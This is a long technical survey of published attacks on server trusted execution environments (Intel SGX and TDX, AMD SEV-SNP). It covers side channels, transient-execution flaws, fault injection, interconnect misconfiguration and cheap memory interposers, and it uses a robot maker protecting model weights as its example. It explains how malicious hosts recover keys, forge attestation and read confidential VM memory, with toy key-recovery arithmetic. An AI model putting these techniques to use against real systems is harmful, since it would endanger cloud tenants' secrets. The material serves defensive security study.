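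The researchers generated more than 8,000 sets of weights in this setting, with test accuracies of 77% to 97%. The victims included ResNet and Transformer networks, running in several versions of PyTorch and as compiled programs. The surrogates also helped the researchers tell whether particular examples had been in the victim's training data. Some of the same researchers later used ciphertext patterns to recover a network's inputs, which in a robot could be camera images.

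These results are less alarming for a large control model than they may sound. Guessing would score about 50% on a balanced yes-or-no question, and a robot that made the wrong choice 23% of the time would be of little use. The attack also starts from a complete record, with millions of entries, of which memory writes repeated a value. Yuan and colleagues assumed that existing tools such as SEV-Step can supply this record, rather than building a new way to collect it. They discuss networks with millions of weights, whereas current robot models can have billions. But a rough copy may still save a thief money, because the thief can improve it by training it on the victim model's answers.

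### Foreshadow, ÆPIC Leak and Downfall

The attacks described so far infer secrets from a program's behavior. Processor flaws can give the host the data directly, and many of them involve transient execution, in which the processor runs instructions speculatively and then discards their results. Those instructions may already have changed the cache, so an attacker can time cache accesses to find out what data they handled.

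Foreshadow, which Van Bulck and colleagues published in August 2018, broke SGX by reading enclave data from the processor's fastest cache, the L1 cache, where it is unencrypted. The attacker marked an enclave's page as unavailable and tried to read it. The processor eventually blocked the read, but until then it kept executing instructions using any matching data in the L1 cache. The researchers extracted the keys that Intel's quoting enclave used to sign attestation reports, which let them pass off an ordinary program as a genuine enclave. Intel replaced the attestation keys and released microcode that clears the L1 cache when an enclave stops running. Because the two threads of a hyperthreaded core share this cache, Intel also made attestation show whether hyperthreading was on. Later processors fixed the flaw in hardware.

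In August 2022, Borrello and colleagues reported ÆPIC Leak, a flaw that made some unused addresses in the processor's interrupt controller return leftover data from the connection between its caches. An attacker with operating-system privileges could read this data directly, without transient execution or timing measurements, although ÆPIC Leak is often grouped with transient-execution attacks. The data included contents of SGX enclaves, and the team recovered AES, RSA and attestation keys. The flaw affected third-generation Xeon processors, the first to have the server version of SGX. Intel corrected it with microcode and renewed the attestation keys.

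In August 2023, Moghimi, then at Google, disclosed Downfall, a flaw in the "gather" instruction, which collects scattered values from memory. When the processor ran ahead, gather could pass on old data that other programs on the same core had left in an internal buffer. Moghimi used the flaw to steal encryption keys from other programs, and it also exposed SGX enclaves. Intel's microcode update stopped gather from passing on the data early, which Intel said could slow some programs by up to 50%. The fourth-generation Xeon processors that introduced TDX did not have the flaw.

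Intel could fix all three flaws with microcode, but each fix addressed one part of the processor and did not rule out similar flaws elsewhere.

### Skyfall

For several years, the best-known attacks of this kind on TEEs targeted Intel. In July 2025, AMD disclosed a group of flaws called Transient Scheduler Attacks (TSA), after *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025) tested how well processors separate programs and VMs from each other. Skyfall, published in November 2026 by a team from ETH Zurich and Google, uses TSA to read data from SEV-SNP VMs.

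The flaw involves a shortcut in the L1 cache. The cache is divided into sets, each with several slots called ways. An address determines which set its data goes in, but the data can be in any of that set's ways. Checking every way would take time and power, so AMD's processors predict the right one with a micro-tag, a small hash of the address. The processor starts working with the data from the way whose micro-tag matches and checks the full address afterwards.

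Because micro-tags are short, different addresses often share one. An 8-bit micro-tag, for example, would have only 256 possible values, so an attacker could quickly find an address whose micro-tag matches that of the victim's address. When the attacker reads from this address, the processor briefly uses the victim's data before it detects the mistake and repeats the read correctly. The attacker's program never receives the victim's data, but that data may already have affected how long other instructions took, which the attacker can measure.

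Earlier TSA attacks used micro-tags from virtual addresses, which programs use and page tables translate into physical addresses. According to the team's website, *SKYFALL*, the processor also computes micro-tags when it accesses memory by physical address or accesses its own internal memory. A virtual address the attacker controls can match one of these micro-tags too, and gaps in the existing TSA fixes made such matches useful to the attacker.

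To run a confidential VM, the processor loads its saved registers. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes how a malicious hypervisor can make the start fail after part of the saved state is already in the L1 cache. The processor then skips its usual cleanup, and the hypervisor can read the leftover state through TSA. Neither AMD's fix for CipherLeaks, which randomizes the ciphertext in memory, nor ciphertext hiding helps, because the copy in the cache is already decrypted.

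The team recovered a VM's register values and a disk-encryption key. With such a key, the host could decrypt everything the robot maker's VM has stored on its disk. Skyfall also exposed data outside the VM: AMD's decrypted microcode updates and memory reserved for System Management Mode, the highly privileged mode in which firmware runs.

To use Skyfall, an attacker must already control the hypervisor, so another tenant can't use it directly. The attack can read part of the saved register state, but it can read the VM's ordinary memory only to a very limited extent. To get the disk key, the team changed the test VM's operating system so that it paused while the key was in the registers. A real attacker couldn't do this, but the researchers say SEV-Step could stop the VM at the right moment instead. This is plausible because single-stepping already gives the host such control, but it would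 make the attack more complicated.

AMD accepted the finding, registered it as CVE-2026-40671 and prepared new microcode, which server makers distribute in firmware updates. In the same week, AMD also corrected its earlier statement that its Zen 5 processors were not vulnerable to two TSA flaws. It now says they are affected in a different way, according to The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026). A third, new flaw may expose data in the L1 cache. Google said it had already blocked attacks between VMs, but that programs inside the same VM could still spy on each other until customers updated their operating systems.

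### Is constant-time code enough?

AMD recommended constant-time code after CounterSEVeillance, and again in *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* (2026), its response to leaks through features that manage how programs share the processor's resources. This is good advice for a small cryptographic library, and following it defeats many of the attacks above. The table shows whether correct constant-time code hides a secret value, such as a key, from each type of observation.

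| What the host observes | Hidden by constant-time code? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Page faults | Yes | The order of pages is always the same |
| Single steps and instruction counts | Yes | The same instructions run every time |
| Cache timing | Yes | The addresses don't depend on the secret |
| Performance counters | Yes | There are no secret-dependent branches or divisions |
| Repeated ciphertext | No | The values written to memory still differ |
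| Power use | No | Power use also depends on the data |
| Data exposed by processor flaws | No | The host gets the data itself |

PowerHooK attacks SEV-ES and SEV-SNP using the processor's built-in power readings. These are normally too coarse to reveal a key, but the attack uses transient execution to make the processor repeat parts of the victim's code, which strengthens the signal enough to extract bytes of an AES key. AMD called this another way of exploiting known vulnerabilities and pointed out that the attack needs access to the power readings, which a supported SEV-SNP configuration can turn off.

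Constant-time code is also hard to write. Wilke notes that researchers have repeatedly found mistakes in code meant to be constant-time, especially when they could single-step it. It is not feasible to rewrite a confidential VM's operating system and all its ordinary programs, such as image decoders, as constant-time code, so constant-time programming suits small enclaves much better than confidential VMs.

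The method also protects only the data a program processes, and usually assumes the attacker knows the program. This is reasonable for cryptography, where the algorithms are public and only the keys are secret. But the robot maker may also want to hide how its model is built. Even if every layer of the network runs in constant time, the host can count the layers and see how long each one takes.

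## How can a malicious host tamper with a protected program?

A malicious host can make a protected program compute wrong results, lose data it has just saved, or react to an event that never happened. Researchers have done all three with software alone. In the most serious attacks, they corrupted the table that protects every confidential VM on an AMD server, which let them read and change everything in a VM that had already passed attestation.

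### Plundervolt

Processors let the operating system adjust their voltage to save power. If the voltage is slightly too low, most instructions still work, but a multiplication occasionally gives the wrong result. In December 2019, researchers published Plundervolt, an attack in which someone who controlled the operating system lowered the voltage while an SGX enclave was running. SGX's memory encryption did not protect against this because the error happened inside the processor, which then encrypted the wrong result and stored it with a valid integrity tag.

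One such error can reveal an RSA key. The public key contains an exponent e and a number N, the product of two secret primes. A signature s on a message m is valid if sᵉ leaves the remainder m when divided by N. To save time, most software calculates the signature separately for each prime and combines the two halves. If one half is wrong, sᵉ − m is still a multiple of the other prime, and the attacker can find that prime by computing the greatest common divisor of sᵉ − m and N.

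For example, let N = 33 (3 × 11), e = 3 and m = 2. The correct signature is 29. An error in the half of the computation for the prime 3 could change the signature to 7. The attacker computes 7³ − 2 = 341, which is 11 × 31. The greatest common divisor of 341 and 33 is 11, one of the secret primes.

Plundervolt recovered RSA and AES keys from SGX enclaves by lowering the processor's voltage until it made calculation errors. The same method made a correctly written program access memory outside its own data, because the processor miscalculated an address. Intel released microcode and BIOS updates that lock the voltage control, and attestation shows whether the lock is on.

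### CacheWarp

When a program saves a value, the processor usually keeps it in the cache and writes it to memory later, so memory holds an old value for a while. AMD's processors have an instruction that empties the cache without writing the new values to memory. By running it while a confidential VM was paused, a hypervisor could discard the VM's latest writes. When the VM resumed, it read the old values from memory.

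Researchers from CISPA and Graz University of Technology published this attack, CacheWarp, in November 2023. It got past SEV-SNP's protections because the VM itself had written the old value at the same address with the same key. The reverse map table (RMP) didn't stop the attack because it records a page's owner, not its contents.

Suppose the robot maker's VM stores 0 when an administrator enters the right password and 1 when the password is wrong. That memory location already holds a 0 from an earlier calculation. An attacker enters a wrong password and the VM writes 1, but the host discards the write. The VM then reads 0 and lets the attacker in. The host has to act at the right moment, which it can do by single-stepping the VM.

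The researchers used lost writes to log in without a password to a server running OpenSSH, the usual program for remote administration, and to gain full administrator rights inside a VM. They also recovered a complete RSA key from Intel's IPP cryptographic library, because a lost write can corrupt a signature just as a low voltage can.

AMD fixed the flaw with new microcode for third-generation EPYC processors and said the fourth generation was not affected. It released no fix for the first two generations, because SEV and SEV-ES don't protect memory integrity.

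### StackWarp

A program keeps local variables and return addresses in an area of memory called the stack. A return address is the location where the processor continues when a function ends. The stack pointer, a register, marks the top of the stack. It changes so often that processors have a small unit, the stack engine, that tracks the changes ahead of the main calculation.

In January 2026, CISPA researchers showed that a host could interfere with the stack engine on AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5. The third, fourth and fifth generations of EPYC, which support SEV-SNP, use Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 cores. Two threads can share one core, and the stack engine's on-off setting affects both. While the VM runs on one thread, the host changes the setting from the other. Some changes to the stack pointer then get lost or arrive late, so the VM looks in the wrong place on the stack and may read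 the wrong variable or return to the wrong part of the program.

The StackWarp attack had much the same results as CacheWarp. Researchers used it to recover an RSA key from one faulty signature, get past OpenSSH's password check and run code in the VM's kernel. Turning off hyperthreading prevents the attack, and AMD has released microcode that fixes the flaw.

AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates the flaw's severity at only 3.2 out of 10, or 4.6 on the newer version of the scale. Both scores rest on the assumption that no confidential data leaks. That may be true of the direct effect, a wrong stack pointer, but it is hard to defend when an attacker can then go on to steal a private key.

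### False interrupts: Heckler and WeSee

An interrupt makes a processor stop what it is doing and run code called a handler. A VM needs interrupts from the hypervisor to learn, for example, that a network packet has arrived. A malicious hypervisor can also send interrupts for events that never happened. Researchers at ETH Zurich published two attacks that use such interrupts in April 2024.

Heckler exploits an old Linux convention in which programs request a service from the kernel by triggering a particular interrupt. If the hypervisor sends that interrupt, the VM's kernel handles it as a request from the running program and writes its response to a register, overwriting the previous value. If the register held the result of a password check, the program continues with a different result. The attack bypassed the checks in OpenSSH and in sudo, a Linux tool that grants administrator rights.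 Other false interrupts look like arithmetic errors to an application and could change the results of statistical programs.

Heckler worked on both SEV-SNP and TDX. Linux developers responded by disabling the old convention in confidential VMs.

WeSee works only on AMD and exploits how a VM shares register values with the hypervisor. When the VM needs to share a value, the processor raises a special exception, and the VM's handler copies the value into shared memory. For some requests, the handler also copies the hypervisor's answer into a register.

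The hypervisor could send this exception when the VM had not asked for anything. The handler would then reveal a register's contents or accept a value the attacker had chosen. By repeating this, the researchers could read and write the kernel's memory. They stole the keys that protected a web server's connections, disabled a firewall and opened a session with full administrator rights. Linux now checks whether the interrupted instruction could have caused the exception.

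AMD's processors also have an optional feature that restricts the interrupts a hypervisor can send, but Linux did not fully support it when the attacks appeared. The fixes for both attacks are in the VM's own operating system, so a customer with an outdated Linux image remains vulnerable even if the cloud provider has updated everything else.

### RMPocalypse

The RMP's own entries protect it from the host, but only once the secure processor (PSP) has written them. Schlüter and Shinde describe two temporary barriers that guard the table until then. One stops the main cores from sending writes to the table, and the other makes the memory controller discard any that still reach it. Once the table is complete, the PSP removes the memory controller's barrier, and the processor starts enforcing the RMP.

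RMPocalypse, published in October 2025, uses the processor's caches to get past these two barriers. During startup, the host could still cache a value destined for the table's memory, and the value stayed in the cache while the PSP wrote the table. After the PSP removed its barrier, the host flushed the cache, which overwrote part of the new table with that value. The RMP didn't block this because the processor checks writes before they enter the cache and treats anything already there as having passed.

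With a single eight-byte write, the researchers changed an entry that protects the table itself, which let them change all the others. They could then forge measurements, insert code into a VM, restore old register contents and turn on debug mode, which lets the host read and change a VM's memory. They confirmed the attack on Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5, all the generations that support SEV-SNP.

AMD released firmware fixes. Schlüter and Shinde report that their write always succeeds, even though AMD describes the flaw as a race condition, meaning that the result depends on timing. The server maker MiTAC Computing repeats AMD's description in its *Security Center*.

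### The network inside an AMD processor

AMD builds its server processors from several smaller chips connected by a network called Infinity Fabric, which carries requests between the main cores, the PSP, memory and devices. Some physical addresses refer to memory and others to devices such as network cards, so Infinity Fabric uses routing rules to decide where each request goes.

The BIOS sets some of these rules, because the motherboard's maker knows which devices are attached. But AMD's threat model treats the BIOS as hostile. In 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich published four attacks in which the host changes the network's settings to interfere with the PSP's access to memory. They call them Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA).

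| Attack | What the host must control | Effect on the PSP | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and BIOS | Its writes disappear | Zen 5 |
| BreakFAST | Hypervisor and a device such as a graphics card | Its writes change the chip's internal settings | Zen 4 and Zen 5 |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | It ignores newer data in the caches | Zen 4 and Zen 5 |
| Mior | Hypervisor, BIOS and a device such as a graphics card | Its reads and writes go to the device | Zen 5 |

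### Fabricked

When an AMD server starts, the PSP sets the routing rules for memory and locks them. The BIOS then sets the rules for devices and asks the PSP to lock those as well. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde) found that a malicious BIOS could skip this request and the machine would still start, with SEV-SNP still working.

This can do harm because the PSP is connected to the same part of the network as external devices, and requests from there follow the device rules first. The danger wasn't apparent at first because SEV-SNP keeps nothing important at device addresses, and the main cores' requests for memory follow the memory rules even if a device rule covers the same address.

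The host can therefore add a device rule that covers the RMP's addresses just before the PSP writes the table. The network then sends the PSP's writes to an address that no device uses, and discards them. The PSP reports that SEV-SNP has started successfully, but the memory still holds whatever the host put there beforehand. The host therefore controls even the entries that should protect the table, so it can remove the rule and edit the table freely.

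The PSP had some protection against this. It built a map of the machine's memory and devices, and checked that the RMP was not at a device address. But the host changed the network's routing, so the map no longer matched it.

Once the researchers controlled the RMP, they turned on debug mode in a running VM. The PSP keeps each VM's settings and measurement in an encrypted page called the guest context page. The host can't decrypt this page, but it can overwrite the page once the RMP no longer protects it. If the host changes the 16-byte block that contains the debug setting, the whole block decrypts to random-looking data. The setting is a single bit, so it has a 50% chance of being "on". If it isn't, the host tries another value.

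This should take two attempts on average. In 1,006 experiments, it took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds. The VM can't detect the failed attempts or the change. In the robot maker's case, the host would wait until the loader had passed attestation and received the decryption key, then turn on debug mode and read the model from memory.

A malicious host can also forge measurements. It first starts the genuine loader and copies its encrypted measurement from the guest context page. It then starts a malicious loader and pastes the copy into that loader's context page. When the malicious loader requests a report, the PSP signs one containing the genuine loader's measurement, so the attacker doesn't have to steal a signing key. In tests, this worked every time.

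An attacker needs to install a modified BIOS. Some servers prevent this with an extra chip that accepts only signed versions, but Schlüter and colleagues point out that this chip is not part of SEV-SNP. The motherboard's maker controls it, and large cloud providers often have their own motherboards, so a provider that wanted to attack its customers could sign the malicious BIOS itself.

The researchers proposed that the PSP check the lock on the device rules and then rebuild its map. They also argued that the PSP's memory requests should follow the memory rules, as the main cores' requests do, but could not tell whether this would need new hardware. They tested only Zen 5 because they lacked suitable motherboards for other chips. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* also lists firmware fixes for Zen 3 and Zen 4, so the flaw affected those too.

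### BreakFAST

Infinity Fabric also has a separate control network, which holds the settings of almost every unit on the chip. Each request on it has a privilege level from 0 (highest) to 7 (lowest). The PSP has level 0 and the main cores normally have level 7, so the host cannot change the most sensitive settings directly.

*BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde) made the PSP change them on the host's behalf. This is a confused deputy attack, in which a privileged program or processor unknowingly uses its powers for someone who lacks them.

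The host starts its own VM in debug mode, which lets it have the PSP write to that VM's memory. It then remaps one of the chip's internal units to addresses that overlap this memory. The PSP allows the write because the host is allowed to debug its own VM, but the chip's internal network delivers the write to the internal unit instead, with the PSP's privileges.

One of these units, called FASTREG, provides a 1 MB window onto the control network. A 12-bit number selects one of 4,096 positions for the window, which together cover all 4 GB of the network's addresses. AMD does not document the unit, and the researchers worked out its function by changing bits, which often crashed the machine, and watching what happened.

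The researchers used the window to turn off the RMP checks on devices. An ordinary graphics card could then write to any VM's memory, including the VM's guest context page. They succeeded in turning on debug mode in all 100,000 trials, needing 2.04 attempts on average and at most 18. They also forged measurements, as in Fabricked.

The researchers changed only settings that AMD had documented in public source code, because undocumented settings may control the chip's voltage, and changing them could damage it. The flaw may therefore allow more than they showed. In its May bulletin, AMD (2026) warned that an attacker with administrator rights might be able to run code on the secure processor.

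AMD has provided firmware fixes. Giersfeld and colleagues also recommend a more general change, in which the PSP would drop its highest privileges whenever it handles a routine request from the host. A misdirected write by the PSP could then change only what the host could already change itself.

### Staleus

The PSP reads and writes main memory, but the latest version of the data may still be in a main core's cache, so the hardware normally checks the caches whenever the PSP uses memory. Some devices can skip this check to save time, and a setting in the link between the PSP and the rest of the chip controls whether the PSP skips it. *STALEUS* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) found that the hypervisor could change this setting.

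Suppose the host wants to read the robot maker's model. It runs a VM with debug mode on and saves a copy of the VM's encrypted guest context page. It then shuts this VM down and starts the genuine one, which passes attestation. Next, the host puts the saved copy in a cache and has the PSP create a new guest context page at the same address. The PSP writes the new page to memory without checking the cache. When the cache writes its contents back to memory, the saved copy overwrites the new page.

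The host now has a second guest context page for the genuine VM, with debug mode on. It uses this page in a request to decrypt the VM's memory, and the PSP carries out the request. The saved page decrypts correctly, so the host doesn't have to guess as it does in Fabricked and BreakFAST.

In another experiment, the researchers interfered with random numbers. A program in the VM requested random data from Linux, which wrote it to the program's memory. While the data was still in the cache, the host had the PSP move the page holding it. The PSP copied the page's old contents from memory, so the program used those instead of the random data. If an attacker can predict the old contents, they can easily guess any encryption key the program makes from them.

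The researchers also replaced the code that handles a simple network message with their own code. To simplify the test, they placed the new code in the VM beforehand.

AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* gives Staleus a severity of 4.0 out of 10 and says that an attack needs precise timing. That fits the experiment with random numbers, where the host has to act before the data leaves the cache, but not the attack that turns on debug mode, which worked every time. AMD also scored the flaw as causing no loss of confidentiality, although debug mode lets the host read all of the VM's memory. AMD has released firmware that fixes the flaw.

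### Mior

Mior, made public in November 2026, redirects the PSP's writes while the PSP is creating the RMP, as Fabricked does. The researchers believe that the PSP reads the values back to check them and would detect it if they were missing, so they sent the writes to the memory of a graphics card that they controlled. The card stored the values and returned them when the PSP read them. XCA's *Mior* (2026), the team's website on the attack, describes this as using a device as memory.

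The PSP's checks passed even though part of the real table, including the entry that protects the table itself, was still uninitialized. The hypervisor could then change the protections of any page. According to The Hacker News, the team turned on debug mode in a VM that had prohibited it and then accessed its memory through the PSP, succeeding in all 1,000 attempts. The team also gave a malicious VM the measurement of a harmless one.

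Both attacks worked with ciphertext hiding turned on. It does not protect against debug mode, in which the PSP decrypts the memory for the host.

The researchers tested only one chip, an EPYC 9135 with Zen 5 cores. They think Zen 3 and Zen 4 may also be vulnerable, but had no Zen 3 or Zen 4 machines whose BIOS they could change. They say Mior is a separate flaw from Fabricked and that the earlier fix does not affect it. AMD has written new firmware for the PSP and planned to send the full update to server makers in December.

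More attacks of this kind are likely. Schlüter and Shinde found that a hypervisor can read between 7 and 10 million settings on the control network, depending on the processor generation. At least four other settings affect the PSP's memory traffic, although changing them has so far only made the PSP stop responding. A systematic search is impractical for outsiders, because a wrong setting often crashes the machine and a restart takes about five minutes. One of the network's 4,096 regions has 262,144 settings, so testing that region alone would take about two and a half years if every test caused a crash.

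AMD could search for dangerous settings much faster, because it has the documentation. It could also lock every setting that affects the PSP before the BIOS runs, so that it wouldn't have to find each dangerous one.

### What Google found in TDX

On Intel's servers, the TDX module handles many of the tasks that AMD assigns to the PSP. The module is software that runs on the main cores, so its flaws are usually programming errors. Google and Intel jointly reviewed version 1.5 and found five vulnerabilities and 35 other bugs, weaknesses and possible improvements.

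The most serious flaw was in live migration, which moves a running VM to another machine. The source machine encrypts the VM's memory and settings, and the TDX module on the destination machine rebuilds the VM from them. Swidowski and colleagues found that a malicious host could interfere while the destination module was importing the settings and switch an ordinary VM into debug mode. The host could then read the VM's entire decrypted state.

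A host can start a migration at any time, so it could wait until the robot maker's VM had passed attestation and loaded the model, as in the attacks on AMD. The flaw affects only VMs whose owners allow migration, so an owner who never needs to move a VM can avoid the risk by disallowing it. Intel fixed the five vulnerabilities before Google published the review.

This flaw was as damaging as Fabricked but had a much simpler cause. Google found it by reading the module's source code with Intel's help, whereas the ETH Zurich team had to work out for themselves how AMD's network behaves.

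### Is AMD's design weaker than Intel's?

Nine of the attacks above work on SEV-SNP, and only one of them, Heckler, has also worked on TDX. The number of published attacks depends partly on how secure a TEE is, but also on where researchers look and what they are able to study. Seven of the nine came from ETH Zurich. When SGX was the best-known TEE, researchers focused mostly on Intel's processors and broke them repeatedly with attacks such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt.

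AMD's processors are also easier to study because the company has published source code for the PSP's SEV firmware and for the software that sets up the processor when it starts. Schlüter and colleagues at ETH Zurich used this code to find the debug setting in the guest context page and the names of the internal units. They also wanted to examine Intel's processors but gave up because the mechanism that checks the internal network is "proprietary and undocumented".

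Still, openness alone can't explain AMD's record. RMPocalypse and the four XCA attacks all exploit the same arrangement, in which a separate processor has to protect memory that it reaches through a network the host can partly configure. AMD has fixed these flaws one at a time, and new ones have kept appearing. Intel's TDX module runs on the main cores and does not depend on such a processor. XCA's *Staleus* (2026) gives this as the reason its attack does not apply to TDX.

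Intel's chips may have similar problems, since they also have internal control networks. Giersfeld and colleagues note that earlier researchers found an undocumented instruction that gives privileged access to several of these networks. Intel's Management Engine, a separate processor on the chip, can also reach many of them, but Giersfeld and colleagues could not determine whether a host could misuse it as they had misused the PSP.

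In an earlier review of TDX, Google considered a hostile BIOS and found no weakness, but complained that it lacked specifications and source code. When it reviewed version 1.5, Google could not read the source code of MCHECK, which verifies the machine's configuration before TDX starts. MCHECK is Intel's main defense against an attack like Fabricked, and the lack of published attacks is weak evidence that it works.

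The comparison also depends on the attacker. By interfering with the memory modules directly, De Meulemeester and colleagues could disrupt VMs on both companies' servers but forged attestation reports only on TDX. If the robot maker fears the host's software, it has good reason to worry about AMD's start-up process, but it can't conclude from TDX's shorter list of attacks that TDX is safer overall.

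## What can someone with brief physical access do?

Someone who can open a server for a few minutes can steal keys from its TEEs, change protected memory or forge attestation reports, in some cases with parts that cost less than $200. University researchers published five such attacks between December 2024 and September 2026. In each, the attacker controls the host's software and also interferes with the memory modules or the wires that connect them to the processor.

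The memory modules and the wires connecting them to the processor carry only ciphertext. But current server TEEs use deterministic encryption, so an attacker can recognize a ciphertext that appears twice. They also don't guarantee freshness, so the processor decrypts an old ciphertext without error.

### The falling cost

*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) described Membuster, an attack that recorded the traffic between a processor and its memory. Hardware enclaves encrypted the data in this traffic but not the addresses, so Membuster revealed which parts of memory a program used. It missed any access handled by the processor's caches.

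*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that such equipment can be built for under $1,000 from second-hand parts. Other teams have built cheaper devices that can also change what the memory holds. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000, and some projects that relied on TEEs had argued that only a well-funded laboratory could carry out the attack.

| Attack | Memory | Cost of parts | Physical access | Reads or alters memory | TEEs affected | What the researchers obtained |
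|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (December 2024) | DDR4 and DDR5 | About $10 | Brief access to a memory module, sometimes none | Both | SEV-SNP | Control over a VM's ciphertext; forged attestation reports |
| WireTap (September 2025) | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Under 45 minutes, with an interposer | Reads | Server SGX | An attestation key |
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | DDR4 | Under €50 | Brief access to fit an interposer | Both | Server SGX and SEV-SNP | Read and write access to enclaves; replay of a VM's old data |
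| TEE.fail (October 2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | About 15 minutes, with an interposer | Reads | Server SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from an SEV-SNP VM |
| DDRop (September 2026) | DDR5 | $159 | A few minutes to fit an interposer | Alters, by dropping writes | Server SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP | On TDX, a VM's decrypted memory and forged measurements |

These prices exclude the server and the researchers' time. DDRop's $159 is based on a batch of ten and also excludes assembly. BadRAM is the oldest and cheapest of the five, but AMD stopped it with a firmware update that doesn't work against the others.

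Shen and Qin note that attacks on memory generally require less of the attacker than fault injection, which makes a chip miscalculate, for example by disturbing its voltage.

### Two addresses for one memory cell

Every memory module has a small chip, the SPD chip, that stores the module's size and other details. The BIOS reads this chip when the machine starts. In BadRAM, researchers from KU Leuven and the universities of Lübeck and Birmingham changed the stored details so that the module appeared larger than it was. SecurityWeek put the cost of the equipment at $10.

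Suppose a tiny memory module has eight cells, with addresses from 000 to 111. If it reports having sixteen, the processor adds a fourth bit at the front of each address. The module uses only the last three bits, so addresses 0101 and 1101 both lead to cell 101.

AMD's reverse map table (RMP) restricts access by address, without checking which memory cell the address reaches. Suppose addresses 0101 and 1101 reach the same cell, and a VM owns 0101. The processor stops the host from writing to 0101, but the host can change the cell by writing to 1101, which looks like an unrelated page. The host still can't decrypt the VM's data, but it can save the ciphertext and restore it after the VM has changed the data.

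*When Memory Lies*, a talk on the attack, calls these extra addresses "ghost memory regions" and covers both corrupting and replaying ciphertext. The team also used the addresses to replace a VM's measurement, so that a VM with a backdoor passed attestation.

BadRAM doesn't always require opening the server. Some manufacturers leave the SPD chip unlocked, for example so software can control the colored lights on gaming memory. An attacker with administrator rights could then change its contents remotely, according to the researchers quoted in Security Boulevard's *AMD Chip VM Memory Protections Broken by BadRAM* (2024). A malicious BIOS could have the same effect, because the BIOS sets up the memory.

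heise online's *BadRAM* describes both Intel's and AMD's chips as affected in principle, but says an attacker has more options on AMD's. Intel's server version of SGX already checked for duplicate addresses at startup, and AMD's firmware update for SEV-SNP added a similar check.

### Aliases that appear after startup

Battering RAM, by researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, gets past these startup checks with an interposer that passes all traffic through unchanged while the machine starts. The attacker then switches the interposer on, and it redirects some addresses to other cells. KU Leuven says the device costs less than 50 euros.

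The attack did the most damage on SGX, because a server encrypts the memory of all its enclaves with one key. An attacker can save the ciphertext of a page in the victim's enclave, have the operating system give the same address to their own enclave, and restore the ciphertext. The key and address match, so the processor decrypts the victim's data for the attacker's enclave. Intel describes the result as arbitrary read and write access to memory that SGX protects.

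SEV-SNP uses a different key for each VM, so one VM's ciphertext is useless to another. But despite AMD's update, the host could again corrupt a VM's memory or restore its old contents, as in BadRAM.

Battering RAM affects systems with DDR4 memory (The Hacker News, 2025). Newer servers use DDR5, which sends commands in a different format that makes it impractical for an interposer to redirect addresses. BadRAM can still create aliases on DDR5 because it changes the module's description of itself, not the traffic on the wires.

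### Ciphertext matched to known values

In WireTap and TEE.fail, both developed by researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, the attacker observes memory without modifying it and builds a dictionary that maps ciphertexts to their values. This is practical only when there are few possible values, which is often the case in cryptographic software.

Intel's attestation uses a signature method called ECDSA, in which the signer picks a new secret number k for each signature. To calculate with k quickly, software commonly splits it into digits and looks up a precomputed value for each digit in a small table.

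In a toy version, k is written in base 4 and the table has four entries. The attacker finds that entry 0 appears on the wires as 3C, entry 1 as 57, entry 2 as 9B and entry 3 as E0. While the program signs a message, the attacker sees 9B, E0 and 57. The digits are therefore 2, 3 and 1, and k is 2 × 16 + 3 × 4 + 1 = 45.

This one number gives away the signer's permanent private key, d. An ECDSA signature contains two public numbers, r and s, chosen so that

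s × k ≡ h + r × d (mod n)

where h is a hash of the message and n is a fixed public number. The sign ≡ means that both sides leave the same remainder when divided by n. Let n = 101, h = 10, r = 7 and s = 37. Then s × k − h is 37 × 45 − 10 = 1,655, which leaves the remainder 39. The private key must be 20, because 7 × 20 = 140 also leaves 39. Real keys have dozens of digits, but the calculation is no harder for a computer.

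WireTap applied this principle to server SGX with DDR4 memory. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* explains that the attack extracted the key that SGX attestation relies on. The researchers could then forge reports that Intel's own verification software accepted. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes how they used a forged report to join Secret Network's test network and received the secret seed that the network's members share.

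### TEE.fail

Four weeks after WireTap, the same universities and the company Synkhronix extended the attack to DDR5. Their targets included fifth-generation Xeon processors, which support both SGX and TDX, and AMD's Zen 5 processors. Intel (2025) also lists fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 platforms as affected.

The interposer could monitor only one memory channel, and an Intel server needs at least eight DDR5 modules, which give it sixteen channels, to enable SGX or TDX. But the host decides where a program's data goes in memory, so the team moved the pages it wanted to observe to the monitored channel. The host can also empty the caches, which forces the data onto the wires, and pause the program at the right moment. The Ritual developer's essay puts the time needed at about 15 minutes. Schneier reproduces a figure of three minutes, which probably covers less of the work.

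On Intel servers, the team targeted the key at the top of the machine's attestation chain. The Provisioning Certification Enclave, which is signed by Intel, uses this key to certify the attestation keys for both SGX and TDX.

Chuang and colleagues recovered the key by watching a single signing operation. The machine had all of Intel's updates, and Intel's verification service rated it "UpToDate", the best possible status. With the key, the team could create and certify its own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report on an ordinary computer. One forged TDX report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at the highest trust level.

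Even if the robot maker required every available update, it could still accept the forged report. Intel has told the researchers that it cannot change the memory encryption through microcode, so processors already in use will stay vulnerable.

Better protection for Intel's signing enclaves would still leave other enclaves exposed. To show this, researchers took a private key directly from Secret Network's enclave and used it to get the network's master key, without needing the attestation keys.

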